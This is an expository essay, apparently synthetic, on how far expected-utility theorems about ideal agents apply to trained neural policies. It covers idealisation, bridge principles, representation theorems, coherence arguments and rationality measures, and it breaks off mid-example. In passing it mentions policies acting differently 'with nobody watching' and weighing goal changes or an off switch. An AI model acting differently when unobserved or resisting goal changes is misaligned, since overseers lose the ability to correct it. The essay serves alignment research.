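# Idealisation in applying expected-utility models to trained neural policies

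## The ideal agent, the trained policy and the link between them

An expected-utility model describes an agent as choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility is a number for how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Economists and game theorists commonly use such models for people and firms. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety use them to prove that such an agent would act in some worrying or reassuring way, and then apply the result to neural networks. But engineers train neural networks rather than building them as expected-utility maximisers, and the trained network may resemble the agent in the proof closely, loosely or hardly at all. How much of the theorem holds for the network depends on further assumptions that are not part of the proof.

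Philosophers of science call this step idealisation. They have long studied it in physics and biology, where scientists routinely use a fictitious system, such as a gas whose particles never interact or a population of infinite size, in place of a real one.

### Expected utility

For a single choice the model is one line of arithmetic. Write P(o | a) for the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. The expected utility of the action, summing over all outcomes o, is

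EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

and the ideal agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road or a short cut. The main road gets the parcel there late but without fail, an outcome with utility 60. The short cut has a 0.7 probability of an on-time delivery (utility 100) and a 0.3 probability that the robot gets stuck (utility 0). The main road scores 60 and the short cut 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so the ideal agent takes the short cut, every time. It would switch to the main road as soon as the probability of getting through fell below 0.6.

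Most tasks involve a chain of choices, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes expected-utility maximisation for that case. An outcome is a whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last. The agent picks a policy, which is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. A world model predicts how the environment responds to actions and so gives the probabilities of trajectories. The ideal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. Levine considers it a serious drawback that this account assumes unlimited computation. An agent with ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, and it must also apply Bayes's rule exactly to revise its beliefs after every observation.

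### What training produces

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable settings, its weights. It takes an input, such as a text or a camera image, and returns a probability for each available action. (For a language model the actions are tokens, the words and word-fragments that make up its text.) The weights start out as random numbers. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs did on a batch of examples, and lower it by gradient descent: a program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step is

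θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and training consists of a great many such steps. In the first stage of training a language model the loss is average surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. In reinforcement learning, which Levine describes as the dominant technique for training agents, a reward function scores actions instead, and the updates make high-scoring actions more probable.

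The trained policy is the mapping from inputs to action probabilities that the network computes after training. Nobody has written a utility function into it. The loss and the reward belong to the training program and shaped the weights without becoming part of them. Levine warns that an agent's effective utility is often not its training reward, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

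Now suppose the delivery robot runs on a trained policy that takes the short cut with probability 0.9 and the main road with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69, against 70 for the ideal agent. The shortfall, called the policy's regret, is only 1. Then snow falls, and the chance of getting through the short cut drops to 0.5. The ideal agent switches to the main road and scores 60. If training instilled only a habit of taking short cuts, the policy still takes the short cut with probability 0.9 and scores 51, a regret of 9. The robot's behaviour before the snow did not show whether it was following a habit or calculating expected utility.

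### Acting as if, and having a goal inside

The sentence "this policy maximises utility" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that, over some range of situations, the policy's choices match those of a maximiser. The stronger claim is that the network contains a represented goal, an internal quantity that stands for what it is to achieve and helps produce its choices. Dovetail's wiki page *Ideal agent* separates the two. The representation theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derives a utility function from consistent preferences, which gives a purely behavioural description. Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents, uses "utility maximiser" to mean a particular structure, an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, with separate parts for values, world model and planning.

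A system can behave as if it maximises utility without representing a utility function, and the reverse is also possible. A large enough table of memorised moves could play chess well without containing a score for positions, while a weak chess program contains an explicit score and still plays badly. The difference matters most when circumstances change. Levine gives the example of a thermostat, which in an ordinary house behaves as if it preferred a certain temperature. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, each drop in temperature triggers more cooling, and the room keeps getting colder. The as-if description was accurate only for the old wiring. A system that held the target temperature as a goal, and had a model of what its output does, could have reversed its signal.

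So an as-if claim is supported only for the situations in which someone has checked that the policy's choices match the ideal agent's, plus any others that a further argument covers. A claim that the network represents goals would apply more widely, but choices alone do not establish it. To establish it, researchers have to find the quantity inside the network that represents the goal and show that altering it changes the choices as a change of goal would.

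### Approximation and idealisation

Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) draws a distinction that helps keep such claims apart. An approximation is "an inexact description of a target system", whereas an idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

Norton illustrates this with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a small friction coefficient, its speed after time t is

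v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, gt, accounts for nearly all of the body's speed. Saying that the speed is roughly gt is an approximation. An idealisation introduces a second body of the same mass, which falls through a vacuum at exactly gt.

For trained policies, the corresponding pair would be "in the situations tested, this policy's regret was at most 1" and "this policy is a rational agent with utility function u". The second introduces a fictitious agent and, with it, claims that nobody measured, such as that it plans, that it would switch roads in the snow, and that it would weigh the consequences of someone altering its goals. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in questions about stacking but not about floating. An ideal agent may similarly be a good model of a policy's choice of road but a misleading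 one of its response to an off switch.

One can always demote an idealisation to an approximation by dropping the fictitious system and keeping the inexact description. Norton shows that the reverse can fail for certain infinite limits. This is a reason to state findings about networks as approximations first, along with the range of situations they cover, and to argue separately for any stronger claim.

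### Bridge principles

Applying a theorem about ideal agents to a trained network requires a link between the two, because the theorem contains the word "utility" and a description of the network's weights does not. Philosophers met this problem when they asked how one scientific theory reduces to another, a debate that *Intertheoretic Relations in Context* (Ricci, 2015) reviews. For Ernest Nagel, one theory reduces to a second if the first can be derived from the second. Thermodynamics has the term "temperature" and the mechanics of molecules lacks it, so the derivation needs an extra statement, called a bridge principle, that temperature corresponds to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In the case of AI, a bridge principle is a stated assumption that connects a term or result of the expected-utility model to a property of the trained policy.

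A bad bridge principle lets one derive anything. Ricci gives a deliberately absurd example that starts from the fact that a kaon consists of an up quark and a strange antiquark. If "kaon" is declared to correspond to hydrochloric acid, "up quark" to a hydrogen atom and "strange antiquark" to a chlorine atom, it follows that hydrochloric acid consists of a hydrogen atom and a chlorine atom. The derivation is valid but worthless. Nagel's safeguard was independent evidence for the bridge principle. Experimenters can estimate the mean kinetic energy of a gas from other data, such as its viscosity, without measuring its temperature. They can then test whether the two are related as the bridge principle claims, which makes the principle a hypothesis that could turn out false.

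The claim "the policy's utility function is its training reward" passes that test of form, since engineers know the reward independently of how the policy later behaves. It is a real hypothesis, though Levine's warning suggests it is often false. The claim "the policy's utility function is whatever its choices seem to maximise" is harder to test. It cannot fail on the choices from which someone inferred the function, so testing it requires new choices in situations outside that set.

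Thomas Nickles described a second sense of reduction, common among physicists, in which a newer theory becomes an older one as some quantity approaches a limit. In relativity, the momentum of a body with mass m and speed v is mv/√(1 − (v/c)²), where c is the speed of light. At speeds far below c, this is approximately the classical mv. The classical formula is half a per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, and at nine tenths the true value is more than twice as large. If the constants in an equation could approach any value, every equation would reduce to every other, so Nickles required that a limit make physical as well as mathematical sense. The same requirement is useful for networks. Engineers can carry out the steps towards a limit of more and more training, but a limit in which the policy's mistakes vanish assumes that the policy approaches the ideal, which is the point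 in question.

### Three kinds of link

Most arguments that apply a result about the ideal agent to a trained policy rely on one of three links, each with a familiar counterpart in physics.

Idealising by a **limiting process** means treating the real system as near the end point of a sequence. The energy of a gas at a fixed temperature fluctuates, and for a simple gas of n atoms the typical fluctuation is a fraction √(2/(3n)) of the average. That is 8 per cent for a hundred atoms and about eight parts in a trillion for 10²², roughly the number in a third of a litre of helium. Physicists can therefore treat the energy as constant. The analogous idea about AI is that policies come closer to the ideal agent as their training or competence increases. The idealisation works for gases because the formula gives the rate at which the fluctuations shrink, so physicists can calculate how far a given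 bottle of gas is from the limit.

A **counterfactual idealisation** describes what a system would do under conditions that do not hold. By Newton's first law, a moving body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. The law describes how a puck would move on a frictionless plane, although friction slows the puck on any real table. Evidence for the law comes from smoother tables, on which the puck slides further. Claims about what a policy would do with unlimited time to compute, or with nobody watching, are idealisations of this kind.

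The last kind concerns a **neglected variable**, a factor that affects behaviour but that the model leaves out. The formula gt, for example, omits air resistance, so it is accurate enough for a stone dropped a metre or two but badly wrong for a feather. The model of the robot contains only two roads and some probabilities, but the trained policy may also respond to the wording of its instructions or the colour of a signpost.

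These categories overlap. We can describe the falling body as a limit (k goes to zero), as a counterfactual (the same fall in a vacuum) or as a case of neglected drag. Each description requires different evidence to support the idealisation. A limit requires a rate of convergence, a counterfactual requires a dependable trend towards the missing conditions, and a neglected variable requires the size of the omitted effect.

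### Premise, departure, conclusion

The falling body also illustrates a complete argument from model to target. The premise is that there is no resistance, and the departure from it is k, which can be measured. The conclusion is that the speed is gt, with an error of at most gkt²/2, a bound that follows from the equation of motion. With k at 0.01 per second, the idealised speed after two seconds is 19.6 metres per second and the error is 1 per cent. After a hundred seconds, the formula gives 980 metres per second, while the true speed is about 620. The formula is less accurate in the second case, even though k is the same, because the error grows with time.

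Some theorems about agents have this form, including one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that Levine presents. An experimenter alters variables in an agent's environment, or hides some of them from view, and tells the agent which alteration is in force. If the agent's regret is at most δ under each alteration, then its choices determine an approximate causal model of the part of the environment that matters to its utility. The model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly. Its error is at most some function γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

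A small calculation shows where such a bound comes from. A doctor's assistant program chooses between two treatments. Treatment B cures half of all patients. Treatment A cures 80 per cent of those with a certain hidden trait and 20 per cent of those without it. The experimenter sets α, the share of patients with the trait. Treatment A then cures a fraction 0.2 + 0.6α of patients, so a perfect chooser switches from B to A at α = 0.5. An observer who sees this switch and knows the other two cure rates can calculate the 20 per cent rate. A chooser with a regret of up to 0.03 may switch anywhere between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55, so the observer's estimate of that rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 25 per cent.

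The theorem also depends on strong premises. The bound on regret has to hold across the whole family of alterations, which a good average score on a benchmark does not establish. The experimenter has to know the utility function beforehand. The agent's decision does not change the variables on which its score depends, so the agent does not have to plan through a chain of consequences. Levine notes that even if all these premises hold, the theorem does not show whether or how the network represents the causal model internally. A theorem that has no γ and covers only a perfect agent gives no information about an imperfect one, even a very good one.

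### When an idealisation is justified

Few theorems about ideal agents have a proven bound on their error when applied to networks. Physicists often work without such a bound too, and philosophers disagree about what can replace it.

The older answer, which goes back to Ernan McMullin's work on Galilean idealisation in the 1980s, is that a false assumption is acceptable if scientists can correct it, at least in principle, and the result survives the correction. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. When Arnold Sommerfeld included it, the energy levels shifted slightly, but the model's main results held. Critics object that scientists never have the complete description they would need to check a model against. Luo and Chua (2026) concede this in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, but argue that scientists need only show that the model is close to something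 more realistic, which may itself contain idealisations.

They describe several ways to do it. One is to place the model in a family with an adjustable parameter. Adding two constants to the ideal gas law, to allow for the size of the molecules and the forces between them, gives van der Waals's equation. Letting those constants shrink shows that the simple law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. Another way is to find the same feature in models with different assumptions. A third is to compare successive refinements of a model with measurements and treat the remaining gap as an error bound on its use. This bound is weaker than a proven one because it holds only for the contexts in which someone has measured it.

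Under this account, someone making a claim about a neural network would have to name the false assumption and relax it. One example is the claim that the delivery robot switches roads at a probability of 0.6. A standard way to relax the assumption of perfect choice is to set the probability of taking the short cut to 1/(1 + e^(−D/T)), where D is the short cut's advantage in expected utility and T is a noise level. With D = 10 and T = 5 this gives 0.88, and as T falls towards zero the robot's choices approach the ideal agent's. With any noise the robot sometimes takes the worse road, but it still favours the short cut exactly when the probability in the claim exceeds 0.6. The policy that takes short cuts from habit does not fit this model at any noise level, so the claimant also has to vary the odds, record the real policy's choices and report how far they differ from the model's predictions.

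Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, doubts that such piecemeal correction is generally possible. Such correction requires that the real system divide into relevant and irrelevant factors, that the model divide into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts match the relevant factors. Rice argues that the best scientific models do not typically meet these conditions. Neural networks look like a hard case too, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and nothing guarantees that the result splits into a part that pursues a goal and a remainder that is noise.

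His alternative draws on models that explain despite being wrong nearly everywhere. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, discusses one from biology that is itself a maximising model. Eiders, a kind of sea duck, often dive for mussels most at the start and end of the period between tides, when the currents make diving least profitable. Heath and colleagues computed the schedule of diving and resting that would maximise a duck's net energy over the whole tidal cycle, including the energy used in digestion. Their model fitted the birds' observed behaviour better than simpler models did. Models of this type typically assume infinite populations, asexual reproduction and constant selection pressures. These assumptions distort natural selection, the process that is supposed to produce the behaviour, so one cannot dismiss them as errors about side issues. Rice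 justifies such models by appealing to universality, the fact that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale patterns. A model that belongs to the same class as its target can reveal how the pattern depends on the constraints.

To meet this standard for a network, the claimant would have to show that trained policies, across different architectures and training data, respond to changes in odds and payoffs in the same pattern as a maximiser. The claimant would not have to find a utility function inside the network, or even list separate errors. Showing the shared pattern is still a substantial task. Physicists can often demonstrate that details do not matter by using a mathematical technique called renormalisation, and the researchers who placed Arctic melt ponds in such a class had data on hundreds of thousands of ponds. The eider model also explains a pattern that biologists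 had already seen, whereas arguments about AI risk usually use the expected-utility model to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. To support such a prediction, the claimant needs a reason to think that the policy will still share the maximiser's pattern in the new conditions.

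## What a utility representation does and does not predict

Whether a utility representation predicts a policy's behaviour in new conditions depends on what the utility function may refer to. A representation theorem is a proof that an agent's preferences obey certain axioms exactly when some utility function describes them. An observer who assumes that a policy's preferences obey the axioms can therefore try to infer the function from a few observed choices and use it to calculate the rest.

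### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

The theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that an agent with this ranking prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B if the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B if the chance is low enough. According to Harris's summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, an agent without continuity would give something up for any chance of something better, however small. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change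 which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · u(o)

Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

The delivery robot shows how the theorem can produce a prediction. We set the utility of an on-time parcel at 100 and that of a stuck robot at 0. If the robot switches from the main road, which delivers late, to the short cut when the short cut's chance of getting through is 0.6, a late parcel must have utility 60. Suppose a ferry arrives on time half the time and late otherwise. By independence, the observer may replace "late" with a 0.6 chance of on time and a 0.4 chance of stuck, since the robot is indifferent between them. The ferry is then equivalent to a gamble with a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance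 of on time and a 0.2 chance of stuck, so the robot should prefer the short cut to the ferry only when the short cut's chance exceeds 0.8. If the robot switches at 0.7 instead, at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

The figure of 60 only marks where the robot switches roads. A trained policy does not come with a preference relation, so the observer has to add a principle linking choice to preference, usually that the policy prefers whichever option it picks, or picks more often.

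### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences, along with the utilities. Thoma explains that since Savage, decision theorists have usually set out a problem as a table. The rows are the available acts, the columns are states of the world outside the agent's control, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state.

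The observer can measure how likely the robot considers snow by offering it a choice between a prize if it snows and the same prize if a spinner stops in a shaded part of its dial. The robot's subjective probability of snow is the shaded share at which it is indifferent between the two. All such measurements agree if the robot's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore any state in which two acts lead to the same outcome when it compares them. Another requires that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the state. Savage derived a single probability function from preferences that satisfy all the axioms, and a utility function unique up to its zero and unit.

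The uniqueness of the probabilities depends on the prize being worth the same in every state. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a prize if it snows and the same prize if it does not. It may give snow a probability of 1/2, or it may give snow a probability of 1/3 and value the prize twice as much in snow, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Both descriptions fit its indifference. If the robot then learns that the true chance of snow is 1/2, the first description predicts that it will stay indifferent, and the second predicts that it will bet on snow.

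### More options than any test covers

Both theorems assume preferences over an enormous set of options. Even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that Savage's set of acts must include, for each consequence, a constant act that produces it in every state of the world. For the robot, one such act delivers the parcel on time even when every road is closed. Fishburn's review of theories of this type lists continuously divisible events as another ingredient of Savage's theory, which is why the observer needed a spinner that could stop anywhere.

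With twenty road conditions and three consequences there are 3²⁰ acts, about 3.5 billion, and about six billion billion pairs of acts to compare. An observer who assumes the axioms needs only twenty numbers to rank all the acts, one for the utility of a late parcel and nineteen for the probabilities of the road conditions. This compression is the theorem's great attraction. But the axioms cover every pair, and a test covers a few thousand at most. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes the theorems as applying to agents whose preferences have "a sufficiently rich and coherent structure". It is doubtful that a trained policy has any preference about an act involving a road that is both closed and open. An evaluator can describe such an act to a language model and record the answer, which is evidence about how the model responds to descriptions.

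### A utility function for any policy

A second difficulty arises even for an observer who knows the whole policy. For example, a robot on a straight track sees a green or an amber light at each of three steps, then moves one metre left or right. For the first two steps, it goes left on green and right on amber, and on the third it does the opposite. The robot does not appear to be pursuing a goal.

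There are 64 possible histories of lights and moves, and this policy can produce eight of them, one for each sequence of lights. Give those eight histories utility 1 and the other 56 utility 0. The policy now has an expected utility of 1, whatever the odds of the lights. Any policy that departs from it after some sequence of lights that can occur scores less. So the robot maximises expected utility, and the same recipe works for every one of the 16,384 different deterministic policies available to it. (A policy that tosses a coin at each step also qualifies, for instance if all histories have the same utility.)

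Suppose an observer who does not know the policy sees the robot go left on green and then right on amber. The next light is green. The utility function above implies that the robot will go right. A second function, which assigns higher utility to the history that ends with a move to the left, fits the first two moves equally well. The claim that the robot maximises expected utility therefore rules out neither move, and it would not have ruled out any move at the start.

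Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this triviality objection against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that strong enough optimisation would remove any inconsistency a human could predict. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) largely agrees with Shah. Its main example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences are circular if outcomes are cities, but they can be consistent if outcomes are whole histories, because the traveller may simply like round trips.

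Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms still substantially constrain an agent that can rank every lottery over histories. But those rankings are hypothetical. As Ngo points out, the theorem concerns preferences at a single moment between mutually exclusive outcomes, so nobody can observe an agent choosing and receiving more than one of them. Judging whether observed behaviour is consistent over time requires a further definition of consistency, which the theorem does not provide.

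The recipe is harder to fit into Savage's framework, where acts have value only through their consequences, because it rewards the robot for the moves themselves. One can get around this by including the lights and moves in the consequence. But a constant act, which has the same consequence in every state, would then have to produce the history "green, left; amber, right; green, right" even when all three lights are amber, which is impossible. The recipe therefore supplies a utility function without the rich set of acts that Savage's theorem needs to derive one.

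Bales concludes that if all we know about an AI system is that it maximises the expectation of some utility function, we cannot predict what it will do, because the function might give a high value only to whatever the system is about to bring about. We can guess at the function from how engineers train such systems, but Bales wonders whether the assumptions about training then produce the prediction by themselves, making the utility framework unnecessary. For a claim about a neural network, we can find out by stating the restriction on utility explicitly and checking what it adds to those assumptions.

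### Utility over end states

The simplest restriction lets utility depend only on the final state. For the robot on the track, that is its final position, which is one or three metres to the left or right of the start. Suppose it prefers one of these positions to all the others. Of the 16,384 policies, only 52 end at the same position whatever the sequence of lights. The restricted claim therefore excludes more than 99 per cent of the policies, including the one described above.

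It also implies that the robot's route to a given position makes no difference to what it does next. An evaluator could test this by bringing the robot to the middle of the track by two routes, left-right and right-left, before its last move. An inconsistent choice might only mean that the robot is indifferent, so the evaluator makes it give up battery charge to choose a particular side. Suppose the robot gives up some charge to finish on the left after left-right, and the same amount to finish on the right after right-left. If more charge is never worse, no utility function over final position and charge can fit both choices. Applying this restriction to a trained policy therefore requires evidence that its choices stay the same when testers vary the history but hold fixed the current state, including whatever the policy can still observe.

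A policy could fail the test and still have a sensible goal. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at the end might not show whether that happened. A rule against lying or trespassing is similar, since it concerns how an agent reaches an outcome. No coherence theorem requires utility to be a function of states. A safety argument that relies on this restriction needs other support for it, such as evidence that the training process scored only end results.

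### Outcomes described independently of the choice

The end-state test works only if the evaluator may treat two slightly different situations as the same state. Ngo observes that the traveller who comes back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If those differences count, the traveller is in a new state, and even a utility function over states can represent the circular trip. People normally ignore such details, so someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later looks inconsistent, even though the second choice leads to an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one.

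So the evaluator has to fix a description of outcomes before looking at the choices. For the delivery robot, it might contain the arrival time, damage to the parcel and the charge used. The utility representation then predicts that the policy's choices will not change when something outside the description changes, such as the colour of the van or the order in which the prompt lists the roads. An evaluator can check this by varying those features. If the prediction fails, the evaluator can reasonably add the missing feature and test the larger description on new choices. But if the evaluator adds a feature after every failure without new tests, the representation can be made to fit any behaviour.

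Ngo concludes that consistency predicts behaviour only relative to the features people consider important, and recommends replacing it with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. Ngo has since lost confidence in the essay's definitions, though not in its general argument. Ngo's conclusion seems too pessimistic where a developer can name the features in advance, because tests can refute the resulting claim.

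Language-model developers already rely on such a claim in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a score to each answer. The usual formula, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. If people prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four, the odds multiply and the formula predicts that they prefer A to C nine times in ten. A measured figure of 40 per cent would show that no single score fits. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that developers lean on the utility theorem to justify a single score although essentially none of its conditions hold for this data. People's preferences drift, they depend on context and framing, they can be circular for complex answers, and they have several dimensions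 that the score merges into one. The formula still has empirical content, because the answers are the same texts in each comparison.

### Stability across contexts

A third restriction requires one utility function for all contexts. If the robot switches roads at a probability of 0.6 on weekday mornings, it should also switch at 0.6 at night, on hospital deliveries, and when a different dispatcher words the instructions, provided the outcomes and their probabilities are the same. This can be tested by fitting the utility function to switching points from some contexts and comparing them with switching points from contexts held back from the fit.

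*Contra “Strong Coherence”* names the strongest version, in which a system acts approximately as if it maximised the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. The essay, whose author rates it as low-confidence speculation, argues that humans and other animals do not fit this description. It proposes that their values are contextual influences on decisions. Applied to a trained policy, this hypothesis makes different predictions from strong coherence. If the robot's switching point is 0.6 on ordinary runs and 0.9 on hospital runs, and stays at 0.9 across many new hospital runs, two utility functions and a rule for when each applies predict its behaviour well. If a separate function is fitted to every run, those functions do not predict behaviour on new runs. Ngo notes that none of the theorems requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although he accepts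 that a highly capable system would probably avoid large changes to its own.

### Simplicity, and goals against habits

The recipe for the robot on the track is unsatisfying partly because the utility functions it produces take so long to describe. Specifying one policy out of 16,384 takes 14 binary digits, and so does specifying the utility function tailored to it. Specifying one of four final positions takes two digits. Fully describing how the robot chooses its route to a position one metre from the start takes fewer than five more, because only 25 policies always end there. A simplicity requirement allows any utility function in principle but gives more initial credence to those with short descriptions.

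Grace (2021) replies to the triviality objection that consistency can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can change how probable different behaviours are. Suppose the robot finishes one metre to the left under all eight sequences of lights. If it aims for that spot, this result is certain. If its policy was drawn at random, the probability is 25 in 16,384, or about one in 655. The observation therefore strongly favours the first hypothesis, even though both count as expected-utility maximisation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between von Neumann–Morgenstern coherence and goals.

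AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the same idea to systems that become more consistent. A creature might be indifferent to trading any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen for a red ball. If something removes this inconsistency, the creature is more likely to end up treating a red ball as worth exactly twelve blue ones than to come to value one peculiar sequence of trades. This is plausible as a claim about which changes are small, but it is still a hypothesis about the process that makes the creature more consistent, and for a neural network it would need evidence from training.

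However, the alternative to a simple goal is rarely a random policy. A robot with the fixed habit "left, right, left" also finishes one metre to the left under all eight sequences, and its habit is just as easy to describe. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can push the robot two metres to the right after its first move. A robot that aims for the spot, and can tell where it is, then moves left twice to reach it. A robot with the habit still moves right, then left, and finishes one metre to the right of the start.

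A goal predicts behaviour better than a list of habits does when circumstances keep changing the means but the end stays recognisable. For a delivery robot that can start from a thousand addresses, a list of routes needs a thousand entries, whereas "it is going to the depot, and this is its map" covers them all. The description can also predict mistakes. If the map shows a bridge that no longer exists, the description predicts that the robot will drive to the missing bridge from many directions, including untested ones. The observer has to choose a vocabulary before measuring simplicity, because a description that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another.

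A description of a policy's habits predicts better than a utility function when the policy's regularities concern actions themselves. "Stop at every red light" is a short rule, but a utility function over final positions cannot capture it. Many trained policies probably need both kinds of description, because some of their behaviour adapts to reach an end and some follows a rule regardless of the result. A fair comparison fits both descriptions to the same sample of the policy's choices and tests them on new situations.

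### Realist and as-if readings

Philosophers disagree about whether a successful representation describes states that produce the agent's choices (the realist reading) or only summarises the choices (the as-if reading). Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems can neither characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees more narrowly that nothing in the theorems indicates that the constructed probabilities correspond to the agent's actual degrees of belief.

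An example from Lyle Zynda explains why. It replaces each probability p with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1, so that an even chance becomes 5.5, and replaces expected utility with a rule that multiplies each utility by (b − 1)/9 before adding. The new agent makes the same choices as the old one in every possible situation, although its degrees of belief are not probabilities and it does not maximise expected utility as Savage defined it. This underdetermination is harmless for someone who only wants to predict the choices of an unchanged policy. Levine notes a more troublesome kind, in which the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world model with a goal. Those pairings can lead to different predictions about what happens next, as the two accounts of the bet on snow did.

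Samir Okasha has argued that the realist reading, which he calls mentalistic, is the better one when decision theory is meant to describe how agents behave. For trained policies, this reading is useful when somebody changes the policy. Suppose engineers retrain the delivery robot on choices between the short cut and the main road until its switching point rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If a single stored value for lateness guides all its decisions, the switching point between the short cut and the ferry should rise from 0.8 to 0.9 without any training on ferries. If the robot has separate habits for roads and ferries, that point may stay at 0.8, even though the same utility function would have described the robot perfectly before retraining in either case.

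## Measuring how far a policy departs from expected utility

Under a representation theorem, a policy's preferences either fit a utility function or they don't. One circular preference among a million comparisons means that no utility function fits them all, and a network that samples its answers will probably produce one eventually. However, no finite list of choices can violate a condition such as continuity. To say how far a trained policy is from the ideal agent, researchers need graded measures that apply to a finite set of answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) assembles several from economics and statistics. None of them requires a correct answer or a human judge. A program generates choice problems, records the policy's answers and calculates how badly they conflict.

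### Betting losses and belief updates

The simplest measure concerns probabilities. The evaluator asks the policy how likely several logically related events are, such as snow tomorrow and no snow tomorrow. Each answer then serves as the price at which the policy would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that the answers fit some probability function exactly when no combination of such bets guarantees the policy a loss. Write p for the stated probability of an event, b for the bettor's stake on it (negative if the bettor sells the bet), and 1 or 0 for whether the event happens. The bettor's profit, summed over the events, is

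Σ b · ((1 or 0) − p)

The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee with stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.6 to snow and 0.5 to no snow, the bettor sells half a unit of each bet, collects 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and pays out 0.50 whether or not it snows. The guaranteed profit is 0.05, and no other stakes guarantee more.

A loss of zero means the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. They can still be badly wrong, since a forecaster that gives snow 0.99 and no snow 0.01 every day in July also scores zero. Andrews reports that in 2025 Paleka and colleagues asked language models for linked forecasts and found substantial inconsistencies, even in models that reason at length first. They also found that consistency predicted accuracy.

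A policy whose probabilities are consistent at one moment may still revise them inconsistently. Suppose a language model reads the results of ten deliveries in its prompt and gives the next one a 0.6 chance of success, and the order of the deliveries carries no information. A Bayesian's current probability would then equal the average of its probabilities after one more result, weighted by the chance of each result. This is called the martingale property. Moving to 0.64 after a success and 0.54 after a failure satisfies it, because 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.60. Moving to 0.7 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.62, a departure of 0.02.

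Testers can draw the extra result from the model's own prediction, so they need no outside data. Falck, Wang and Holmes used checks of this type in 2024 to argue that language models do not learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. Kim and colleagues documented violations again in 2026 and reduced them by further training, according to Andrews. Zero departure is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient, because a model that answers 0.6 whatever it reads also shows zero departure, even though it learns nothing.

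### Afriat's index

To measure preferences, the evaluator gives the policy a budget, states the price of each good and records what it buys. If the policy buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, the purchase reveals x to be at least as good as y. A conflict occurs when a chain of purchases reveals x to be at least as good as y, but the policy bought y when x cost strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases fit a utility function that increases with the amount of every good if and only if they contain no such conflicts.

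Suppose the policy has 10 to spend. At prices (2, 1) it buys four units of the first good and two of the second, written (4, 2). At prices (1, 2) it buys (2, 4). It spends all its money both times. But (2, 4) would have cost only 2 × 2 + 4 = 8 at the first prices, and (4, 2) would have cost 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 at the second. The policy therefore reveals a preference for each bundle over the other.

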